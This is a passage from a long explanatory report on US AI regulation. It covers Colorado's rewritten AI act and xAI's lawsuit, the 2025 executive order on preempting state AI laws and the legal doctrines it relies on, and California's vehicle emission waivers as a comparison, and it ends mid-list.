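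xAI could still challenge the remaining disclosure duties as compelled speech, and could still object to the regulation of companies outside Colorado. Its record on disclosure isn't encouraging, though. Cooper and colleagues report that xAI had also sued over a California law requiring transparency about training data, and that the trial court had refused to block that law. xAI's appeal was pending in late April 2026.

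### Where the rules and the lawsuit stand

The attorney general's office published proposed rules on 11 August 2026. Byte Back (2026), a law blog, says the draft spelled out when an AI system "materially influences" a decision, which determines whether the law applies. The draft also extended duties to midstream developers and set standards for meaningful human review.

The Colorado Attorney General's Office promised a revised draft by 23 September in its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The revision was dated 6 October, 13 days late. The public hearing was on 26 October, and as far as the public record shows, the office had not adopted final rules by early December.

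xAI hadn't renewed its challenge by mid-November either. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists just one entry after the April order, a lawyer's withdrawal on 2 October. There was no injunction motion, no amended complaint and no order ending the pause, so the pause almost certainly still holds. It has had little practical effect so far, because neither law has yet applied. From 1 January 2027, companies will have a legal duty to follow SB 26-189, but the attorney general won't be able to penalize violations covered by the order.

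According to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026), the act takes effect on 1 January provided that the attorney general finishes the rules by then. The attorney general's office gives the date without that condition. If Davis Polk is right, late rules would postpone the companies' duties as well as the penalties.

Business groups have pressed for more time. On the day of the hearing, Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked the state to wait at least 12 months after publishing final rules before applying them, or else to allow a grace period or staged deadlines. The office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw objected that this promise wasn't binding and left "egregious" undefined.

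He has a point, especially since Weiser's term ends in January 2027 and a successor could take a harder line. The court's order is more dependable because xAI sued Weiser in his official capacity, so the order also binds his successor. Weiser's office offered companies only leniency, even though the order seems to forbid enforcement altogether. The office may believe that the order protects only xAI, or it may have been thinking about the period after the pause ends.

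Companies that want to avoid this uncertainty can prepare for January. LawFuel reports that several law firms advised clients to build compliance around the statute's text, follow the rulemaking and assume the date will hold.

A chatbot company has another reason not to rely on the pause. Colorado also passed a chatbot safety law in 2026, which takes effect on the same day and requires operators to estimate users' ages and have procedures for responding to suicide risk. The order covers only laws that replace or amend SB 24-205. xAI might argue that this includes the chatbot law, because the Colorado Attorney General's Office describes it as amending "section 17", apparently the same part of the state's consumer code. That argument seems weak, since the chatbot law is about a different subject.

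### Whether the lawsuit caused the rewrite

The timing suggests that xAI's lawsuit may have contributed to the rewrite. No bill existed when the company sued, and Polis signed one 35 days later. Legislators removed the duties that xAI and the Justice Department had attacked most strongly. LawFuel says the legislature sped up its work because of the court case, and Cooper and colleagues had predicted in April that the suit might prompt new efforts to amend the law.

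But Colorado's leaders had wanted to change the law for almost two years, and xAI's own complaint contains some of the best evidence of this. Polis expressed "reservations" when he signed SB 24-205. A month later he, Weiser and the senator who had introduced the bill announced that they wanted to revise it. In May 2025 Polis and Weiser joined other Colorado politicians in asking legislators to delay the law until January 2027, when its replacement is now due to start. Weiser called the law "really problematic" that August.

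The new law's content also predates the lawsuit. In March 2026 Polis released a framework, drafted by a working group he had set up, that replaced bias audits and detailed plans for reducing discrimination with notices to consumers. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* describes several features of the framework that reappear in SB 26-189, including explanations after adverse decisions, human review, and records that companies must keep for three years.

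The bill's late introduction doesn't show that legislators were reacting to xAI either. The 2024 bill also arrived near the end of its session, and Brianna Titone, a state representative who co-sponsored it, told Bloomberg Government that waiting until the end of a session was "par for the course" on a subject this complicated. She expected a rewrite to pass before the law took effect.

The court's order may even have made a rewrite less urgent. Before 27 April, the unpopular law was due to start on 30 June unless legislators acted. Once Weiser couldn't enforce it, companies would have faced no penalties for months even if legislators had adjourned without passing anything.

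Legislators had failed to agree on a rewrite in both the regular and special sessions of 2025, so success in 2026 was not assured. The lawsuit may have made another failure less likely by showing legislators that the federal government was willing to fight Colorado in court. It probably had little influence on the new law's contents. Its effect on whether the bill passed is harder to judge, because the governor's framework already had broad support from industry and consumer advocates, according to his office, and the final votes weren't close.

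## The White House attempt to override state AI laws without Congress

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, five months after the Senate voted against a moratorium on state AI laws. The order directed federal agencies to sue states, withhold grants from them and look for existing federal powers that might displace their rules. It didn't suspend any state laws. These laws stay enforceable unless a court or Congress acts, according to the law firm ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025).

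### The case for a single national rule

Trump gave three main reasons in the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He argued that 50 different sets of rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups. He also argued that states increasingly require companies to build ideological bias into their models, and gave Colorado's 2024 act as his example. Finally, he objected that some states regulate conduct outside their borders. All three reasons reflected a worry that regulation would slow American companies in a race with foreign adversaries.

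The point about start-ups applies to some state laws much more than others. California's and New York's frontier laws mostly exempt small companies, but Colorado's act doesn't, so a start-up that sells hiring software nationally has a better reason to complain about Colorado's.

Many state officials also want Congress to act, though not necessarily to stop the states from regulating. In September 2026 a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress for a comprehensive framework, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026). Trump told his advisers to draft a bill setting a "minimally burdensome" standard that forbids conflicting state laws. The bill was not to preempt otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, most data center matters or the state's own use of AI. Those exceptions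 cover only the proposed bill, and nothing in the order stops the Justice Department from suing over a child safety law.

### What each part of the order can do

The order gave federal agencies five main jobs besides the draft bill.

| Instrument | Deadline | What it can do in law | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Litigation Task Force | 10 January 2026 | Ask a court to block a state law | Created on 9 January |
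| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | 11 March 2026 | Nothing by itself, but other parts of the order depend on it | Publication unconfirmed |
| Condition on broadband grants | 11 March 2026 | Withhold some federal money from a state | Can't apply until Commerce identifies a state's law |
| Federal Communications Commission proceeding | 90 days after Commerce publishes its list | Lead to a preemptive rule, if Congress has given the commission the authority | No deadline unless Commerce has published |
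| Federal Trade Commission policy statement | 11 March 2026 | Explain how the commission reads its statute | Proposed on 1 July, apparently not final |

The attorney general set up the task force a day before the deadline. According to the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), its only job is to challenge state AI laws, and its members come from the department's Civil Division and several senior offices. The task force gave the department no new legal power, since the department could already sue states.

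A federal lawsuit has advantages over a company's, though. States have no immunity when the United States sues them, so the Justice Department can sue the state itself instead of having to find the right official. An injunction would also probably protect every developer. The Supreme Court's 2025 decision limits judges to relief for the parties in the case, but a court could hardly protect the federal government's interest while the state kept enforcing the law against some companies.

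The order suggests two legal theories for these lawsuits: that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, and that existing federal regulations preempt them. LawAI, a research institute that studies AI law, pointed out that the task force may also use any other legal basis the Justice Department can find. The department's best-known intervention, in xAI's Colorado lawsuit, relied instead on equal protection alone.

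In November 2026 the Justice Department created another AI task force. It will coordinate the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to Dille (2026), *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*. Suing states is a different job, so the new group doesn't obviously replace the old one.

It is unclear whether the Commerce Department ever published its list, and no official copy seems to be available. In March, S&P Global reported that the department was expected to publish it by the 11th, and AI Law Wiki's *News March 11 2026* (2026) states that it did so that day. But AI Law Wiki also dates the Federal Trade Commission's policy statement to 11 March, which the commission did not propose until 1 July. Both documents were due on 11 March, so the site may have recorded deadlines as if they were events.

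Under the order, a state with a law on the list of "onerous" laws loses access to some leftover money in the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, which Congress created in 2021 to extend high-speed internet. The condition covers only "non-deployment" funds, which are for purposes other than building networks. S&P Global estimated that billions of dollars in broadband funding are at stake.

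States would have good arguments against such a condition. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of highway money from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol, but it required conditions to be clear and related to the grant's purpose. The 2021 broadband statute contains no condition about AI laws. The order requires the Commerce Department to explain how differing AI rules threaten broadband projects, presumably to show that the two subjects are related.

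Congress also controls federal spending, so an agency can add a condition to funding only if a statute allows it. In *San Francisco v. Trump* (2018), a federal appeals court held that the president couldn't withhold grants from cities over their immigration policies without Congress's authorization. Trump's AI order applies the broadband condition only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", so the condition may apply only narrowly.

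The order also told every agency to consider attaching conditions to its discretionary grants. A state that already had an objectionable AI law could keep its money by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law while it received the grant. The state wouldn't have to repeal the law, but companies would face no state penalties under it for a few years. If the law let injured people sue, the agreement probably wouldn't stop them.

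### Whether state AI laws burden interstate commerce too much

The administration's first theory relies on the dormant Commerce Clause, under which courts almost always strike down state laws that favor local businesses over outsiders. The frontier AI laws treat in-state and out-of-state developers alike, so a challenger would have to rely on weaker parts of the doctrine.

Courts usually judge an even-handed state law by the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). They uphold the law unless its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. In that case, an Arizona official ordered a grower to pack its high-quality cantaloupes in Arizona so that they would carry the state's name. The grower had been sending them to its packing plant in California, 31 miles away, and a new plant would have cost about $200,000. The Supreme Court ruled for the grower because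 Arizona's interest in its reputation for fruit didn't justify making a company build an unnecessary plant.

The administration's argument that states regulate beyond their borders became harder to win in court after *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small enclosures. Almost all the pork eaten in California comes from other states, so most of the farmers who would have to change their methods were outside California. The producers argued that a state can't control business practices outside its borders. All nine justices rejected a near-automatic rule against state laws with large effects elsewhere.

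The producers also lost their *Pike* claim 5–4, but the majority disagreed about why. Justices Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett thought judges couldn't sensibly weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral objections to cruelty. Gorsuch and Thomas, along with Justices Sotomayor and Kagan, thought the producers hadn't shown a substantial burden. The four dissenters would have let the claim continue. *Pike* therefore survives, and a case with strong evidence of a burden could still succeed.

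An AI developer could argue that it trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest state effectively sets the rules for everyone. The pork producers lost with a similar argument, that pork from many farms passes through a shared supply chain and that separating California's share was impractical. Publishing a safety plan and reporting incidents is also a small burden for a large developer, much lighter than the burden a state would impose by dictating how companies train their models.

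A developer would have a better case if two states had incompatible rules. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), Illinois required trucks to have curved mudguards and Arkansas required straight ones, so a truck couldn't legally cross from one state to the other without changing its mudguards. The Supreme Court struck down the Illinois rule, which shows that a court can resolve a true conflict between states without a federal statute. But the Court in *Ross* treated cases about trucks and trains as a distinct group, so judges might not extend *Bibb* to AI models.

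*Ross* also left open challenges to laws that directly regulate transactions in other states. In June 2025 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, upheld an injunction against a Minnesota limit on price increases for generic drugs. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Upholds Pause on Minnesota Generic Drug Law* (2025) reported that the judges thought the manufacturers would probably succeed because the law applied to transactions "wholly outside of Minnesota".

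This ruling could help xAI's claim that Colorado's law reaches too far. Suppose a California developer licenses hiring software to a Texas employer, which uses it to reject an applicant who lives in Denver. If Colorado regulated the terms of the license, the case would resemble the drug case. If Colorado required only that the employer explain the decision to the applicant, it would be protecting someone within its borders. The Eighth Circuit's decision doesn't bind courts in Colorado, California, New York or Illinois, so judges there could rule differently.

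### Why an agency needs authority from Congress

Federal agencies can preempt state law when Congress has given them the power to make binding rules on the subject. In *Geier*, the Supreme Court's airbag case, a Transportation Department regulation preempted a state-law claim. Congress has not explicitly given either of the two commissions a similar power over AI models, but the AI order is based on the assumption that both already have it.

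*Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) shows what happens when an agency simply announces that federal law preempts state law. Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, lost part of her arm after a medical worker injected a nausea drug incorrectly. She sued the drug's manufacturer over its warning label and won. The manufacturer argued that the Food and Drug Administration had approved the label and had declared, in the introduction to a 2006 regulation, that its approvals preempted lawsuits like hers.

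The Supreme Court upheld Levine's award 6 to 3. It gave the agency's declaration no weight, partly because the agency had changed its long-held position without letting the public comment. The Court said agencies may have useful knowledge of how a state rule affects a federal program, but judges don't defer to an agency's conclusion that federal law preempts the state rule.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has already lost a court case over a similar attempt to override state laws. In 2018 it repealed most of its net neutrality rules, which had stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, and barred states from adopting such rules. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court let most of the repeal stand but struck down the blanket ban on state rules. The judges held that the commission could not override state rules because it had decided that it lacked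 the authority to impose such rules itself.

Such a dispute can last for years. Companies did not have to follow California's net neutrality law for about two and a half years, although no court had blocked it. The Justice Department sued on the day the governor signed the law in September 2018, and the state agreed not to enforce it while the *Mozilla* case continued. The department dropped its lawsuit in February 2021, a judge refused the internet providers' request for an injunction that month, and the law took effect in March.

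The FCC would need a statute that lets it require reports from AI model developers. Its main statute covers communication by wire and radio. A duty to disclose how a company tested its model has little to do with transmission, even though a chatbot sends its answers over the internet.

The commission also can't expect judges to accept its reading of that statute. Under *Chevron v. NRDC* (1984), courts deferred to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may still find an agency's reasoning persuasive. A novel claim of authority over AI is therefore considerably riskier than it would have been under *Chevron*.

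### The theory that a state can compel deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a more specific argument, based on the ban on unfair or deceptive business practices in Section 5 of its statute. The order told the FTC to explain when that ban preempts state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". The commission voted 2 to 0 to propose a statement, which it released on 1 July 2026, 112 days late. It took comments until 31 July.

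Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* reports that the FTC assumes people generally use AI to get accurate predictions and recommendations. The commission thinks a company may be deceiving its customers if it secretly steers its system toward some other goal, even if it is trying to obey a state law. A state law that causes such steering would conflict with Section 5. The FTC (2026) called such a law "impliedly preempted" to the extent of the conflict and named Colorado's act as an example.

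The principle behind this is sound. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority Is Limited* accepts that a state law requiring companies to deceive consumers would, in theory, conflict with Section 5. If a state ordered a chatbot company to give false answers about election results and advertise them as accurate, federal law would surely prevail.

It's hard to find a real state law that does this. Moriarty (2026) notes in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that by the time the FTC published its proposal, Colorado had repealed the duty that might have led companies to adjust their systems. The commission's summary still cites the "recently revised" Colorado act as an example of a law that could lead companies to steer their outputs, but the act's remaining duties don't require a developer to change any output.

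Disclosure is an even bigger problem for the preemption argument. In its summary, the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) says that a company may avoid deception if it is truthful about its model's aims and makes clear that it is putting other goals ahead of what customers would expect. A company that disclosed this could obey both federal and state law, unless the state banned the disclosure.

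The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that usually favors light regulation, reached a similar conclusion. It told the FTC that state AI laws generally don't make it impossible to comply with the FTC Act. The FTC could instead argue that they obstruct what Congress wanted. But Section 5 of the Act doesn't mention AI, and every state has its own consumer protection law, which the FTC has worked alongside for decades.

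The commission's idea of accuracy is also ambiguous. A hiring model trained on past decisions may accurately predict whom managers would have chosen, yet do a poor job of finding the best workers. If those managers undervalued some applicants, correcting the scores could make the model better at identifying the workers employers want. A court would have to decide what the customer thought the score measured before it could call the correction deceptive.

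Even a correct theory would need a stronger legal form than a policy statement, which binds neither companies nor courts. The FTC has preempted state law before, but it did so with a binding rule. Zweifel-Keegan cites the Credit Practices Rule, which in the 1980s banned certain harsh debt collection methods that some states allowed. Creditors sued, and a federal appeals court upheld the rule because the commission had written it to displace state laws only where they directly conflicted with it. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Supreme Court explained that federal statutes can displace state law but federal officials' enforcement priorities can't.

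Critics asked the commission to withdraw the proposal. EPIC (2026) argued that the commission had neither shown how following a state law deceives anyone nor identified any authority to preempt. The digital rights group EFF (2026) agreed that the commission lacked authority and also raised a free speech objection. It thought the commission would become the judge of which AI answers are accurate enough, and that requiring disclaimers would make this worse. The order directs the Commerce Department to look for state disclosure laws that violate the First Amendment, so the commission's remedy could face the same kind of challenge as the laws it is meant to displace.

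EFF also worried that AI companies would face informal pressure, regardless of the statement's legal force. A company might drop a fairness adjustment to avoid a federal investigation. The FTC usually can't impose a fine for a first violation of Section 5 alone, but an investigation is expensive, and a settlement can bind a company for 20 years. The commission appears not to have adopted a final statement by early December, so companies still don't know how seriously to take the threat.

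### What courts and states did in the first year

No court appears to have ruled on either of the order's two theories in a case about a state AI law. The most important decision so far about such a law concerned Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which make realistic nude images of real people. That decision depended on free speech and timing.

Minnesota enacted its nudify ban on 7 May 2026, and it took effect on 1 August. A company that lets users make nudified images can face a penalty of up to $500,000, and victims can sue for damages. xAI sued on 27 July, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment. On 18 August the Justice Department filed a statement in the case. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the department argued that the law goes further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry,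 but took no position on the injunction.

Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes him as saying that a company truly fearing irreparable harm would have sued sooner. xAI had waited 81 days after the law's enactment. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports that the company planned to suspend features for Minnesota users while the ban applied.

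That response may weaken future Commerce Clause claims about product features, because it suggests that a company can follow one state's rule without changing its service everywhere. It is less relevant to laws on training, since a developer can't easily train a separate model for each state.

On 2 October the Eighth Circuit granted xAI an injunction against Minnesota's AI nudification ban while its appeal continues. The ban had been in effect for 62 days. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). It therefore offers other courts little guidance and doesn't show that the judges accepted any of the Justice Department's arguments.

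The funding threat didn't stop states from passing AI laws. New York's governor signed the first version of the state's frontier act eight days after Trump's order, and Illinois followed in July 2026. Minnesota's legislators approved the nudification ban 197 to 1, so members of both parties were willing to risk a dispute with Washington. Colorado removed the duty Trump had criticized, but its governor had wanted to change that law since 2024.

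It is harder to establish whether the threat persuaded any legislature to weaken or abandon a particular bill. Most bills fail anyway, and a legislator who fears losing broadband money can vote against one without giving that reason. The threat was also vague, because without a confirmed Commerce list a state couldn't know which of its laws would put its money at risk, or whether amending a bill would keep it off the list.

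## California's car and truck emission rules

Congress barred states from setting their own vehicle emission standards, but gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) the power to make an exception for California. Congress has passed no similar law for AI, so the FCC and FTC have to look for authority in old statutes. But the EPA's decision on California has often changed when a different party took over the White House. Companies plan vehicles years before they sell them, so they have repeatedly had to guess which rules would apply.

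### How the waiver works

California began regulating vehicle pollution in 1957, about a decade before the federal government did. The first federal law on vehicle emissions, passed in 1965, didn't override state rules, so manufacturers faced the prospect of a different standard in every state. Judge Beryl Howell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounts this history in *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*. In 1967 Congress overrode state rules and let only California continue to set its own.

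The ban on state standards for new vehicles is in section 209(a) of the Clean Air Act, and California's exception is in section 209(b). California must first determine that its standards, taken together, protect public health and welfare at least as well as the federal ones. After giving the public a chance to be heard, the EPA must waive the ban unless it makes one of three findings:

- California's determination was arbitrary.
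- California doesn't need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions".
- The standards are inconsistent with section 202(a) of the act, which mostly means that manufacturers couldn't develop the technology in time.

Because California compares whole sets of standards, one of its limits can be looser than the federal limit if others are tighter. In the 1970s the state kept a looser limit on carbon monoxide so that manufacturers could meet a tighter one on nitrogen oxides, which cause smog.

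Since 1977, section 177 has let other states adopt California's standards if they copy them exactly and give manufacturers two years' notice, so no state can write a third version. *Daimler Truck North America LLC v. CA Air Resources Board* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, quotes an earlier court's statement that manufacturers had feared 51 standards and wanted one, and ended up with two. Under a similar system for AI incident reports, New York could choose between a federal deadline and California's 15 days, but it couldn't have its own 72-hour deadline.

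Seventeen states and the District of Columbia follow at least some of California's standards. Howell cites state estimates that the states following California account for about 40 percent of new cars and other light vehicles and 25 percent of new heavy trucks. A decision about California's waiver therefore affects a large part of the national market.

A state AI law binds companies from its effective date unless a court blocks it, but federal law preempts a California emission standard until the EPA grants a waiver. Section 209(b) sets no deadline for the EPA's decision, and the agency's silence never counts as approval. The table shows how this worked for five recent rules, with the dates on which the EPA published its decisions.

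| California rule | What it requires | First model year | EPA decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Clean Cars II | A rising share of zero-emission cars, reaching 100 percent in 2035 | 2026 | Granted 6 January 2025 |
| Advanced Clean Trucks | A rising share of zero-emission trucks | 2024 | Granted 6 April 2023 |
| Omnibus | Truck engines that emit 75 percent less nitrogen oxide, with a further cut in 2027 | 2024 | Granted 6 January 2025 |
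| Advanced Clean Fleets (sales requirement) | Only zero-emission trucks | 2036 | None, because California withdrew its request on 13 January 2025 |
| Phase 2 greenhouse gas | Lower greenhouse gas emissions from trucks | 2021 | None, because California never asked |

California asked the EPA for the Omnibus waiver in 2022. The EPA published its approval after the first model year the rule covered had ended. California withdrew its waiver request for the 2036 truck requirement a week before President Trump's second inauguration, presumably because it expected the new administration to refuse.

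### How elections changed the EPA's answer

The EPA has granted California more than 100 waivers and has refused only one in full. In 2008, it refused a waiver for the state's first greenhouse gas limits for cars. It reversed that decision in 2009, five months after President Obama took office.

In September 2019, during Trump's first term, the EPA withdrew the greenhouse gas and electric-car parts of a waiver it had granted in 2013. Section 209(b) covers granting and refusing waivers but doesn't mention withdrawing them, so the agency argued that the power was implied. It also argued that California didn't need its own greenhouse gas standards to deal with conditions in the state, because climate change is a global problem. California replied that the test is whether it needs a separate emissions program at all, and that its smog plainly justified one.

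California and other states sued in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which put the case on hold after President Biden took office. The EPA restored the waiver in March 2022, about two and a half years after withdrawing it, and no court decided who was right.

Fuel companies and 17 Republican-led states then challenged the waiver's restoration. Autobody News' *Federal Court Upholds Reinstatement of California’s Emission Standards Waiver* reported that the appeals court dismissed their case in April 2024 because they lacked standing, meaning they hadn't shown that a ruling would remedy an injury to them. The judges saw too little evidence that car makers would change their plans in time if the waiver ended.

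The Supreme Court disagreed with the appeals court, ruling 7 to 2 in *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (June 2025) that the fuel companies could sue. Justice Kavanaugh reasoned that rules designed to reduce gasoline use presumably do so, and that striking them down would therefore probably help companies that sell it. The Court didn't decide whether the waiver was valid and sent the case back to the appeals court, which doesn't appear to have ruled since.

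*Diamond* makes it harder for California and the manufacturers to settle a dispute between themselves. No car maker had challenged the 2022 restoration, and several defended it in court. Companies that the emission rules don't regulate can now keep a lawsuit going if those rules are likely to reduce their sales.

### Congress cancels three waivers

Eight days before the *Diamond* ruling, Trump signed three resolutions canceling the waivers for Advanced Clean Cars II, Advanced Clean Trucks and the Omnibus rule. Shepardson (2026) reports in *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules* that Toyota, General Motors and other car makers had lobbied for relief from the state's rules.

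Congress acted under the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 statute that lets it cancel a federal agency's rule by a simple majority in each house, without the 60 Senate votes most bills need to get past a filibuster. A canceled rule counts as never having taken effect, and the agency can't issue a substantially similar one unless Congress passes a new law. A later president therefore couldn't restore these waivers as easily as the Biden administration restored the one from 2013.

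The act applies only to rules, and the EPA had always treated a waiver as an order deciding one state's application. When it granted the three waivers, the EPA stated in its notices that the act didn't apply. The Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress, had reached the same conclusion in 2023 about an earlier waiver, and the Senate's parliamentarian agreed. Even Senator Mike Lee, who wanted to abolish California's exception, had written that Congress couldn't use the act against waivers. The EPA sent the three waivers to Congress anyway in February and March 2025, and both houses had voted to cancel them by 22 May.

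California and ten other states sued on 12 June 2025, the day Trump signed the resolutions. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States*, they argue that the EPA relabeled the waivers as rules to give Congress a pretext for using the fast procedure. Even if Congress misused that procedure, the resolutions would be hard to overturn because both houses passed them and the president signed them, which is how any federal statute becomes law. The Congressional Review Act also bars courts from reviewing decisions made under it.

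On 19 February 2026, Judge Haywood Gilliam heard the federal government's motion to dismiss the case. He said some of the claims faced "a significant challenge" because of a 2019 appeals court ruling about an earlier resolution (Law360, *State of California et al v. United States of America et al*). But he also saw "some irregularity" in how Congress had acted (California Insider, *Federal Judge Grapples With California Emissions Standards Repealed by Congress*).

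The case was still pending in early November 2026, almost 17 months after the states sued. The latest ruling, from the Ninth Circuit in July 2026, decided only that three trade groups for car makers and dealers have a right to join the case. Gilliam had kept them out in December 2025, reasoning that the federal government would represent their interests.

The cancellations remain in effect while the case continues. Jones Day's *Active Battle Over the California Clean Air Act Waiver Continues* (2025) noted that neither side had asked for a preliminary injunction by August 2025. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Vehicle Emissions Standards (California v. United States, N.D. Cal., 3:25-cv-04966)* lists no such request since then.

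### Judge Howell's order on four more waivers

On 12 June 2026 the EPA announced that it was sending Congress four more waivers, the oldest from 2009. They covered greenhouse gas limits for cars, an earlier set of car standards called Advanced Clean Cars I, the 2022 restoration of that program, and small engines such as those in lawn mowers. This time California sued before Congress voted.

The EPA argued that the Congressional Review Act barred the court from hearing the case. Howell agreed only in part. In her view, the EPA had either changed the legal status of the waivers, a decision a court can review like other agency decisions, or sent Congress a misleading report. She assumed that the agency hadn't meant to mislead Congress and reviewed the change.

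On 2 September 2026 Judge Howell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia granted a preliminary injunction. She ordered the EPA to restore the situation that existed before its announcement, correct its public statements, and report on its progress by 21 September. On 11 September she also ruled against the EPA's submission of two further waivers, for ships and harbor craft.

Her orders bind the EPA but not Congress. The House was preparing to vote on the ship and harbor craft rules even after her second ruling (Shepardson, 2026, *Trump administration appeals ruling blocking EPA from sending California auto emissions rules*). The administration appealed on 15 September.

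The appeal was still pending in early November. Shepardson (2026) reports in *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling* that the Senate majority leader and other senior Republicans filed a brief on 4 November accusing Howell of usurping Congress's power over its own procedures. By then the Senate had effectively run out of time to use the fast procedure on the four vehicle and engine waivers. The injunction therefore has lasting value to California even if an appeals court later reverses it, although the EPA might try to submit the waivers again.

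Timing partly explains the difference between 2025 and 2026. In 2025 California waited until the president had signed the resolutions, so it had to ask a judge to set aside acts of Congress. In 2026 it needed only an order against an agency, which it got in about ten weeks.

### The car makers that made a deal in 2019

Car makers split in 2019 over whether to side with California or the federal government. In July, two months before the EPA withdrew the waiver, Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW agreed with California to cut the average greenhouse gas emissions of their new vehicles by about 3.7 percent a year through model year 2026. The Obama administration's rules had required cuts of nearly 5 percent a year, and the Trump administration later settled on 1.5 percent.

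The companies promised to meet this target nationwide and not to challenge California's authority. In return, California would accept the national target in place of its own stricter rules. The four companies could then design one fleet for all 50 states and would have less catching up to do if a later president tightened the federal rules. Volvo Cars joined them in signing final agreements in 2020.

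The Justice Department opened an investigation into whether the four companies had broken antitrust law by acting together. It closed the investigation in February 2020 without taking action.

In October 2019, General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler asked to join the waiver lawsuit in support of the Trump administration, arguing that the country should have a single federal standard. In response, California announced that it would stop buying state fleet vehicles from companies that didn't recognize its authority.

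General Motors left the lawsuit on 23 November 2020, less than three weeks after Biden's election victory became clear. Toyota and Fiat Chrysler followed in February 2021. No court had ruled in the meantime, so the companies were almost certainly responding to the election. General Motors changed direction again by 2025, when it lobbied Congress to cancel California's newer car rules.

### The Clean Truck Partnership

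Truck makers tried to get similar certainty from California in 2023. Their trade association had sued the state in 2022, arguing that the Omnibus rule gave manufacturers less than the four years' notice the Clean Air Act requires. The association dropped the lawsuit, and the California Air Resources Board (CARB), which writes the state's emission rules, opened talks with the industry that fall.

The result was the Clean Truck Partnership of July 2023. CARB announced that ten manufacturers had signed, including Daimler Truck, Volvo, PACCAR, Cummins, Ford and General Motors. CARB agreed to match the EPA's nitrogen oxide limits from 2027, to give at least four years' notice of new requirements, and to keep rules stable for at least three years. The manufacturers promised not to challenge California's waivers and to follow its rules whatever the outcome of any lawsuit over them.

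PACCAR said at the time that the agreement gave it "regulatory certainty". But the companies had also accepted a rule for which CARB had no waiver, requiring all new trucks sold in California to be zero-emission from model year 2036. The agreement contained no penalties for breaking it.

Opponents soon sued the manufacturers for signing the agreement. The Nebraska Attorney General's Office sued in November 2024 to have the agreement declared void. The parties ended that case with a joint filing in which, according to the office, the manufacturers conceded its point. The American Free Enterprise Chamber of Commerce, a business group, sued the signatories in Illinois in December 2024, arguing that the agreement was a way to enforce preempted standards.

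After Congress canceled the waivers, California and the federal government gave the companies opposite instructions. CARB announced on 23 May 2025 that it would keep enforcing its rules even if Trump signed the resolutions. On 7 August the Justice Department wrote to Daimler, Volvo and International, ordering them to "immediately cease and desist" from complying with the partnership and California's preempted rules.

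Four days later those three companies and PACCAR sued CARB in federal court. The four companies made 99.9 percent of the heaviest trucks sold in the United States in 2024, according to Transport Topics' *Truck OEMs Score Win Over CARB in Clean Trucks Lawsuit*. They told the court that they were "caught in the crossfire", according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Daimler Truck North America LLC v. California Air Resources Board*. The Justice Department joined the case on their side.

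The two instructions contradicted each other, but the rules behind them probably didn't. The Clean Air Act stops California from enforcing a preempted standard, but it lets Daimler build a truck that is cleaner than federal law requires. The department's letter also named no penalty for ignoring it. The companies' main problem was that they had to either spend heavily to comply with rules that might be invalid or ignore them and risk fines if they were valid.

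Antitrust law gave the companies a firmer reason to abandon the partnership. The Federal Trade Commission had been investigating whether the partnership restricted competition, much as the Justice Department had investigated the 2019 deal. The day before they sued, the four truck makers wrote to the commission, saying the agreement had become unenforceable when Trump signed the resolutions. Each company said it would decide independently which trucks to sell.

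### Which trucks and cars manufacturers could sell in the meantime

Manufacturers normally need CARB's certification for each model year before they can sell new vehicles in California. Certification often takes more than 60 days, and selling without it can cost up to $48,788 per vehicle. The companies therefore needed an answer for their 2026 models well before any court could decide whether the resolutions were valid.

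CARB replaced its May announcement on 25 August 2025, two weeks after the truck makers sued. Its new notice offered manufacturers three ways to get approval:

- They could meet the newer California standards whose waivers Congress had canceled.
- They could meet the older California standards that those had replaced.
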